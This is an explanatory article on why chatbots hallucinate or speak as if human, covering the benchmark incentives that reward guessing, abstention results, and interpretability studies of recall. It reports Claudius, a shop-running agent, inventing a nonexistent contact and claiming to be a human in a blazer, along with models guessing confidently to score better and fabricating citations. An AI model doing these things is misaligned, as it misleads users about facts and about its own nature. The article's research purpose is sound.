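# Why chatbots hallucinate or respond in human-like ways, and whether chat logs can reveal the triggers

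## What hallucinations and human-like replies are, and how a chatbot writes a reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers typed messages with text from a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of writing which words tend to follow others. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods confidently or write as though they were people.

Chatbots can easily be prompted to state falsehoods confidently. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a well-known case of human-like writing. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, set up a small shop in its San Francisco office and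 had a version of Claude run it. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer.

A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its input does not support. The word fits loosely, since the program does not misperceive anything. Requiring the statement to be plausible excludes errors such as a misspelt greeting, which nobody would take for a fact. Some researchers instead count any statement not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The choice of definition matters for lucky guesses. If DeepSeek-V3 had produced the right date by the same process that gave the wrong ones, the answer would have been true but still ungrounded. Checking replies against the facts misses such guesses, so a count of false statements understates how often a model guesses.

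A *human-like response* is a reply in which a chatbot speaks as if it were human or had feelings, a body, a past or relationships. Most are less dramatic than the blazer example. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the phrases "our ancestors" and "our bodies" to explain why humans crave sugar. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects 395 exchanges from research papers, news and social media. In one, Google's Gemini says it experiences qualia, the felt qualities of experience, when it eats pizza.

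Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, sort human-like behaviour into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states, and relationship-building with the user. In one example that shows all four, a user mentions getting anxious at parties and asks how the chatbot copes. The reply sympathises, recommends deep breaths as if from experience, and mentions stepping outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming. The full list of 14 behaviours is broad and includes mere use of the pronoun "I" and validation of the user's feelings. Both appeared in more than half of the messages from all four chatbots tested, so counting every behaviour on the list makes human-like replies look nearly universal.

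A reply can be both a hallucination and human-like. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that the agent, Claudius, first described a business deal with a nonexistent "Sarah" at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. After an employee pointed out that she did not exist, Claudius claimed to have signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next day it promised customers delivery in a blazer, which it did not have, and a red tie. Other human-like replies can't be fact-checked. When a chatbot writes that it is sorry to hear about a bereavement, no document can show whether that is true. This is a practical reason to label hallucinations and human-like replies separately.

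### What a hallucination conflicts with

Researchers commonly divide hallucinations by what they contradict. A "factuality" hallucination contradicts established knowledge about the world, while a "faithfulness" hallucination contradicts the instructions, the material supplied with them, or text the model has already written. Huang et al. (2023) made this distinction in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, keeps it.

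Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used three labels on 800 question-and-answer pairs from real conversations. Of the 251 hallucinations they found, 157 conflicted with the facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with the surrounding context. Their examples show how the labels work, and also where they strain:

- **Facts.** A user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy as an object gains when someone lifts it to 100 metres. The chatbot answered no. The right answer is yes.
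- **Request.** A user asked how to make amphetamine and got a short description of the drug.
- **Context.** A chatbot set up the correct equation for a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, then wrote further lines that did not follow from it.

The energy answer gives the same formula for both objects and then concludes that their energies differ, so it contradicts itself as well as physics. The amphetamine reply, at least as quoted, contains no made-up information. It reads more like an attempt to evade the request, and calling it a hallucination uses the word too loosely.

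The division also determines what a checker needs. A checker can find conflicts with the request or the conversation by reading the text alone. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the question shows that the answer is 1. Checking the birthday requires an outside source.

### Human-like text and the reader who sees a person

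DeVrio and colleagues use "anthropomorphism" to mean attributing human-like qualities to things that are not human. Readers do this with little encouragement. In the 1960s the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noticed that users of ELIZA, the first chatbot, shared deeply personal secrets with it, a reaction now known as the ELIZA effect. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports a study by Sophie Körner and colleagues at the University of Mainz, in which human judges correctly distinguished AI-written self-descriptions from human ones about 83 percent of the time. People tended to attribute personalities to the chatbots even when they knew that an AI had written the text.

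The wording still has some influence. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk to either a highly or a minimally human-like chatbot, and the participants' impressions were consistent with the behaviours the researchers had measured in the text. So a researcher can count human-like phrases in a log but has to ask readers what they made of them.

A chatbot's text alone does not settle whether the model feels anything. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested a set of prompts 25 times each on OLMo 2, a small open model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The question "Are you conscious?" produced 23 denials, while telling the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly produced 19 affirmations. Asking it for a diary entry as itself produced an account of a human day 24 times, with riverside walks and birdsong. The model was the same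 for every prompt. Šekrst argues that training installed the denials too, so a denial is no better as evidence than an affirmation.

Larger models show the same reversals. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet described "a quiet alertness" after a prompt to focus on its own processing, but flatly denied having experiences under other conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to discount such reports: human writing is full of first-person accounts of experience, and a model trained on it can reproduce them whatever its own condition. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) trained classifiers on the *activations* of open models, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes text. They found no clear sign that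 the models' denials of sentience were untruthful. This result concerns what the models "believe" in a functional sense. Kaiser and Enderby write that the question of whether the models are sentient "has no empirical answer".

### How a reply comes about, token by token

Text enters the model as *tokens*, pieces about the size of a word or part of one. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the reply. If *c* is everything the model received and *x*₁ … *x*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

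P(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)

A setting called *temperature* controls how likely the draw is to pick a lower-scoring token. The program divides each score *z* by the temperature *T*, then gives token *i* a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). For example, three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the first rises to 87 percent. A guide from the University of Virginia recommends 0.1 to 0.3 for focused answers and 0.8 to 1.0 for varied ones, and notes that only people who use the model through its programming interface can change the setting.

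This helps explain the birthday test. As an invented example, suppose the model assigns a 5 percent probability to starting its reply with "I don't know" and spreads the other 95 percent over many dates. Nearly every run will then produce a date, and separate runs will mostly produce different ones. The model's tendency to give a date is stable, even though chance determines which date it gives in a particular run.

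The loop has no step that checks a sentence against the facts. Many chatbots now search the web or run code before they answer, and many write out some reasoning first. But the search results enter the loop as more text, and the same loop writes the reasoning.

### How training makes a chatbot

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. The result is a *base model*, which continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, as Šekrst notes, because questions often follow one another in ordinary text. Good prediction takes more than grammar. Marks and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story about a woman who wants a job reference from a former colleague.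 In the continuation, the colleague secretly pursued the same job and wrote a lukewarm reference. Producing that plot requires some model of what each character wants and knows.

*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. They then commonly have annotators compare two candidate answers, train a second network to predict which one the annotators prefer, and adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the second network and adjusts the model directly on the compared pairs. The dialogue stage is much smaller than pretraining. For OLMo 2, it used about 0.65 billion tokens, roughly one six-thousandth of the four trillion used in pretraining. Šekrst points out that no one checks the model's internal states at any point;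 the annotators judge text.

Both behaviours arise partly from these stages. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model, and that the usual tests then reward guessing over *abstention* (declining to answer). Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one character, the *Assistant persona*, from the many the model learned to imitate.

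### What the model receives besides the question

The user sees a message box, but the model receives a longer document in which hidden markers show whose turn it is. When Šekrst removed these markers, most of the self-description the model had been trained to give did not appear. No rewording of the question had as large an effect.

A *system prompt* usually comes before the user's first message and contains standing instructions that the user does not see. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the system prompt for Claudius, a model running a shop. It begins "You are the owner of a vending machine" and includes a warning of bankruptcy if the balance falls below zero. Someone who read only the shop's messages to customers would not know that the model had these instructions.

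The *context window* is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* puts the limit for the company's flagship models at up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the input at each turn of a conversation is all the previous history plus the new message. That history includes the model's own earlier replies, so the model can base its third reply on something it made up in its second. Some services also keep a *stored memory*, notes from past conversations that the service adds to the input of new ones. Because history and stored memory differ between users, the model may receive quite different input from two people who type the same words.

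### Three kinds of cause

Someone who asks "Why did the chatbot write that?" may be asking about its training, the computation that produced the reply, or the conversation. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

- **Training origin:** what in the training data or the rewards created the tendency. For the birthday, candidates are the rarity of the fact in the training text and the rewards for guessing.
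- **Internal computation:** what happened inside the model between the question and the reply. Something in the activations favoured a date over "I don't know".
- **Trigger:** a feature of the input that makes the behaviour more likely when everything else is held fixed. The request to respond in the form DD-MM might be one, since it leaves little room for doubt.

A feature *f* of the input is a trigger for a behaviour *B* when P(*B* | input with *f*) is greater than P(*B* | same input without *f*). Each reply is a random draw, so establishing this takes repeated runs of both inputs. The order of events at the shop is not enough to identify a trigger. Claudius claimed to have signed contracts in person soon after an employee challenged the story about Sarah. The challenge may have prompted the claim, or the agent may have been about to make it anyway.

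### What a chat log records and what it lacks

A *chat log* is the stored text of a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with any data the collector kept about it. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from which Ren and colleagues drew their examples, holds a million conversations from April to August 2023, with labels from an automatic filter for unsafe content. Some conversations have personal names blanked out for privacy, which makes it impossible to check the answer to a question like the one about Kalai's birthday. Ren and colleagues dropped all conversations with blanked-out names.

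A log of this kind records the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in order, which makes it useful for spotting possible triggers. But it usually leaves out much of what produced the replies.

| Usually missing | What it would show | Kind of cause the gap hides |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The role, tone and limits set in advance | Trigger: the cause may lie in text that the log omits |
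| Stored memory | What the service added from earlier conversations | Trigger, for the same reason |
| Exact model version | Which training the model had, and which network ran | Training origin and internal computation |
| Sampling settings | How much the reply owed to chance | Trigger: a lucky or unlucky draw can pass for an effect of the wording |
| Activations | What the model computed on the way to the reply | Internal computation |
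| Training data | Whether the model had met the fact or the phrase before | Training origin |

A log may well name the product or the model family, but developers update models under the same name, so a change in behaviour between March and June could come from the users or from the update. Researchers can sometimes recover missing information later. If developers have published the training data, anyone can search it. Šekrst, for example, counted how often phrases such as "as an AI language model" occur in public collections of pretraining and post-training text. If the model's weights are public and the full input has been kept, researchers can run the logged text through the same model and record the activations. Only the developer can do this with a closed model.

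## Why training leads models to guess

The best-known account of where hallucinations come from is the September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, the source of the birthday test. They prove a theorem about pretraining that holds even if the training text contains no false statements. Their other claim, that tests reward guessing, is an argument about incentives, so a reader can accept the theorem and still doubt how much the incentives explain.

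### From recognising valid statements to writing them

The theorem links two tasks: classifying statements as valid or invalid, and generating valid statements. Any language model can be used as a classifier by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier is poor, the model must also generate errors, at roughly twice the classifier's error rate.

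To state this exactly, take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into the valid ones, *V*, and the errors, *E*. The training text follows a probability distribution *p*, and the base model has learned a distribution *p̂*. The classification test draws half its statements from *p* and half at random from *E*. The classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

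err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- **|*V*|/|*E*|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the statements that the classifier accepts; δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training text.

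The proof covers the two ways the classifier can go wrong, which are accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. Each error has a probability of 1/(2|*E*|) in the test, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that. The model gives rejected statements about as much total probability as the training text does, with a discrepancy of at most δ. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones can take up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and the rest has to go to errors.

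The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, and it is informative only when the last two terms are small. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never generates a false statement, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from its training text. Both fit the training distribution badly, so δ is large and the bound doesn't require them to make errors.

δ should be small for an ordinary base model. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all of those probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions of the training text. Training adjusts the model to make improvements of this kind, so a well-trained model should have few left to make. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, in which the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its actual accuracy well.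 The match was worse after reinforcement learning.

This bound doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. It would also apply to a program that produced whole paragraphs at once, if that program fitted the distribution of its training text equally well.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. A person's name and job don't reveal their date of birth, so a model has either met the date in training or has not. For facts of this kind Kalai and colleagues derive a floor under the error rate from a simple count. A *singleton* is a question that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

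err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c* and "min" picks the question with the fewest. A birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong answers.

Counting the facts seen only once to predict errors draws on a method from Alan Turing, who used such counts to estimate how much a sample has missed. If many species in a naturalist's sample turned up only once, there are probably many others that did not turn up at all. Likewise, if many people's birthdays appear only once in a model's training data, many others are probably missing. The model can memorise a birthday that appears once, but it goes wrong on people whose birthdays are missing, and the singleton rate estimates how often such people come up.

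Suppose 20 percent of the birthday examples are singletons and δ is zero. The second term subtracts 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the third term subtracts another half point, leaving a minimum error rate of about 19 percent. With a million examples, the third term is nearly 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8 percent. The paper's figure of errors on at least 20 percent of birthday facts is therefore a reasonable approximation only for very large collections. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, so the minimum is close to the best a calibrated model can achieve.

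This result relies on the strong assumption that each correct answer is picked at random from the possible answers, independently of all the others. Birthdays nearly satisfy this, but most facts don't. *Innovation* (2026) finds a similar dependence on assumptions in the 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala that this result extends. One form of the older bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and Kalai and Vempala removed that limitation by assuming more about how probable the individual facts are.

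Kalai and colleagues discuss two cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. National capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is about zero, so the bound gives no information, and models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles should also include few singletons, because authors, publishers and other writers repeat them in many places, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing them. This is consistent with a lower bound, but rarity can't explain one of the most familiar kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

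### Weak models and errors in the data

A model can also err on facts that do follow a pattern, if it represents the pattern badly. An extreme case is the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time when the two openings are equally common. DeepSeek-V3 has similar trouble counting the letters in "DEEPSEEK", because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and gets the right count.

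The theorem assumes error-free training text, which no developer has. Large collections contain mistakes, and base models reproduce some of them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also points to outdated and contradictory sources. Ten years of news, for example, contains several confident answers to who runs a given company. Post-training has reduced some errors of this type, notably common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It does less to reduce errors about obscure facts, perhaps because annotators can recognise a single widespread myth, while obscure facts are too numerous to correct one by one.

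### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

In principle, developers could eliminate hallucinations in post-training by teaching the model to abstain, as Vempala, one of the paper's co-authors, said in a talk. The paper's second part offers an explanation for why they haven't.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to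 a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" may well score below a partly invented answer.

Their remedy is to announce a penalty. Each question would carry an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, with *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, a guess is worth on average

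*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 60 percent confident, the values are:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average value of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2; the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.)

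Some national exams penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE for engineering schools, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues build on this practice by proposing that the question itself state the penalty and that the main benchmarks adopt it. They argue that a separate hallucination test does little good when hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

### What happens when the instructions change

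OpenAI's own models illustrate the trade-off. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For the *Nature* version of their paper, they ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the same questions twice, once without mentioning scoring and once with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
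|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, rerun, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rerun, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In 2025, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The rerun is more informative because it changes the instruction and keeps the model fixed. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its accuracy rose by about 6 points and its error rate by 56. Its low error rate under the plain prompt therefore came mostly from declining to answer, not from knowing more than o4-mini. Its 16 percent accuracy under that prompt also looks less like ignorance and more like the result of a policy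 of declining, which accuracy scoring penalizes.

The *Nature* version also tests whether a change in scoring would make a known remedy worth adopting. In this crude remedy, the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. Kalai and colleagues tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With no scoring rule in the prompt, it cut errors in all four but also cut accuracy, for GPT-5 from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who cares about the accuracy ranking would leave it out. When each wrong answer lost one point and the prompt stated that rule, the remedy raised every model's score. GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

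Stating the rule in the prompt did not make the models cautious enough, though. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores before the remedy, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. Better benchmarks might encourage developers to train this overconfidence away.

### Raters, and facts the model never learned

Benchmarks influence a model indirectly, usually by guiding developers' choices rather than by adjusting the model's parameters. Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The preference stage of post-training acts more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how annotators often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. The network that predicts their choices picks up the same bias and passes it on to the chatbot. This can happen without any benchmark. If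 an annotator can't check a date, a reply that includes one will often look better than "I don't know."

The example dialogues used in post-training can encourage guessing even when every answer in them is correct. Suppose an annotator looks up the birthday of an obscure chemist and writes it into a model answer. If the date wasn't in the base model's training data, the model could only produce it by guessing. Enough examples like this could teach the model to give specific answers whether or not it has the information.

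Experiments at least partly fit this explanation. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of examples) on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists that study with three others that found models struggle to acquire new facts through fine-tuning. The early improvement suggests that the damage depends on how long training continues, and that a few unfamiliar facts need not ruin a model. A developer can also avoid much of the risk by first testing what the base model knows and using "I don't know" as the example answer for anything it doesn't know.

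### Whether models now abstain more

The best current evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed it to penalise wrong guesses but not abstentions (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to the one-point penalty above. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By April 2026 the highest net score the company reported was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At the start of November 2026 it was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the two scores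 suggest.

The November results also show two different ways to do well. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrong. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and left about 37 percent unanswered or only partly answered. Fable 5.1 ranks higher on accuracy, but Carbon moves ahead when each wrong answer loses a point. Fable 5.1 might suit users who can easily check its answers, but Carbon is the better choice for those who can't.

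Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, so the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that can answer very few questions can still get a low rate by declining nearly all the others. In August 2026 the lowest rate in the site's listing, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

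Anthropic's own reports on its models are mixed. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic describes the model as markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, answered "unsure" to 55.2 percent of a set of deliberately obscure multilingual questions and got 12.1 percent wrong, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that model's system card. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, when answering factual questions without access to sources, abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score. Anthropic also found in testing that Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases.

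Some leading models now abstain far more than o4-mini did, but there is no steady trend from one release to the next. The tests also use hard questions, mostly answered from memory, so the rates don't carry over to everyday use, where many questions are easier and many chatbots can search.

### How much the theory explains

Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots need not hallucinate, though news coverage often treats their theorem as proof that they always will. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The theorem covers "I don't know" as a possible answer, but only for a model that abstains about as often as its training text does. Post-training that teaches a model to abstain more moves it away from the training distribution, so δ grows and the floor disappears.

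*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" on every possible input, which they take to mean that hallucination is inevitable. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, and that would seem to include an honest "I don't know". Their proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model has to make something up.

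Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. It gives the model more facts, so the model should have to guess on fewer questions. But when a search finds nothing, or finds conflicting information, a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess. Search also does little to prevent mistakes like miscounting letters.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects to this whole approach. It argues that hallucination comes from the nature of generative models, which produce likely text with no connection to the world, and that changing the rewards cannot supply that connection. It is right that changing the rewards cannot give a model a fact it lacks, such as Kalai's birthday. But it somewhat misdescribes the approach, since the pretraining theorem is itself a claim about generative models, not rewards. It also has trouble explaining why an instruction to guess raised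 GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21 to 77 percent without changing the model's connection to the world. To abstain on the right questions, a model doesn't need to know the answers, but it does need some usable sign of its own uncertainty, and there is evidence that models have one.

The weaker part of Kalai and colleagues' argument is the step from benchmarks to training. They show that accuracy scores reward guessing and that many prominent benchmarks use them, but not how much of any model's guessing results from this rather than from annotators' preferences or lack of knowledge. Developers can evidently resist pressure from these benchmarks. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than its predecessor's, and Gemini 4 Carbon often abstains even though the field still reports accuracy.

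*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a way to separate the causes. The study compares questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, this difference should matter little. The study also looks for effects of post-training and the prompt, which would point to rewards as a cause.

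Another objection is commercial. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that users would not put up with a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30 percent of their questions. That figure is not a measurement of ordinary use, and the 20 percent in Kalai and colleagues' birthday example is only an illustration, based on a question unlike most everyday ones. Still, if users turn away from chatbots that abstain, developers will have a reason to train models to guess, even if the benchmarks change.

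## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

A model's activations differ in several ways between answers it can recall and answers it has to guess. These differences are the evidence that models have a usable sign of their own uncertainty. Researchers found most of them in small open models. In some experiments, they also changed the activations and saw the answers change, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation alone.

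### How researchers read and change activations

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which every layer adds to. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feed-forward layers transform the information at each token, using thousands of units called *neurons*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a score for each possible next token.

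The simplest tool for reading hidden states is a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates the probability of something such as "this answer is false":

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** and *b* are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights **w** define a *direction*, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the probability.

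A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To test that, researchers *steer* the model. While it runs, they add a multiple of a direction **d** to the hidden state,

**h**_new = **h** + α**d**

and check whether the answer changes. The number α sets the strength of the push.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* gets around this by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

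**h** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + a constant

Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of nonzero *a*'s, so only a few directions are active at once. Many directions respond to one recognisable thing, such as the names of famous athletes. Researchers call these directions *features*, meaning features of the activations, not of the user's message. They label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation that needs testing.

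### Familiar names and the default of declining

The best-known account of how a model invents an answer is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced the feed-forward neurons, and traced how those features influenced each other on a given prompt. They then tested their hypotheses by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

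Without the usual chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The tracing suggests that the difference arises because features active in any exchange between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which makes declining the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for the familiar name activate a "known answer" group, which suppresses the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

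The interventions mostly fit this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of the sport.

Errors can arise when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without intervention, Haiku declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, but it invented a paper when the researchers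 strengthened the "known answer" features.

A well-known author's name could switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even if the model can't recall a title by that author. This may help explain invented references, which rarity in the training text cannot explain. But the Karpathy example is a single case, so it doesn't show how many false citations arise this way.

The account is also incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The interventions had to be quite strong compared with the features' natural activity, which suggests that the account is missing other parts of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

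### Name recognition in open models

Independent evidence for the central idea came from smaller models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between, then looked for features that were active on only one of the two groups.

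The best features worked for all four kinds of name and were clearest in the middle layers. One was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Another was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. A typing error in a name can therefore change the recognition signal, so misspelling is a plausible trigger to test.

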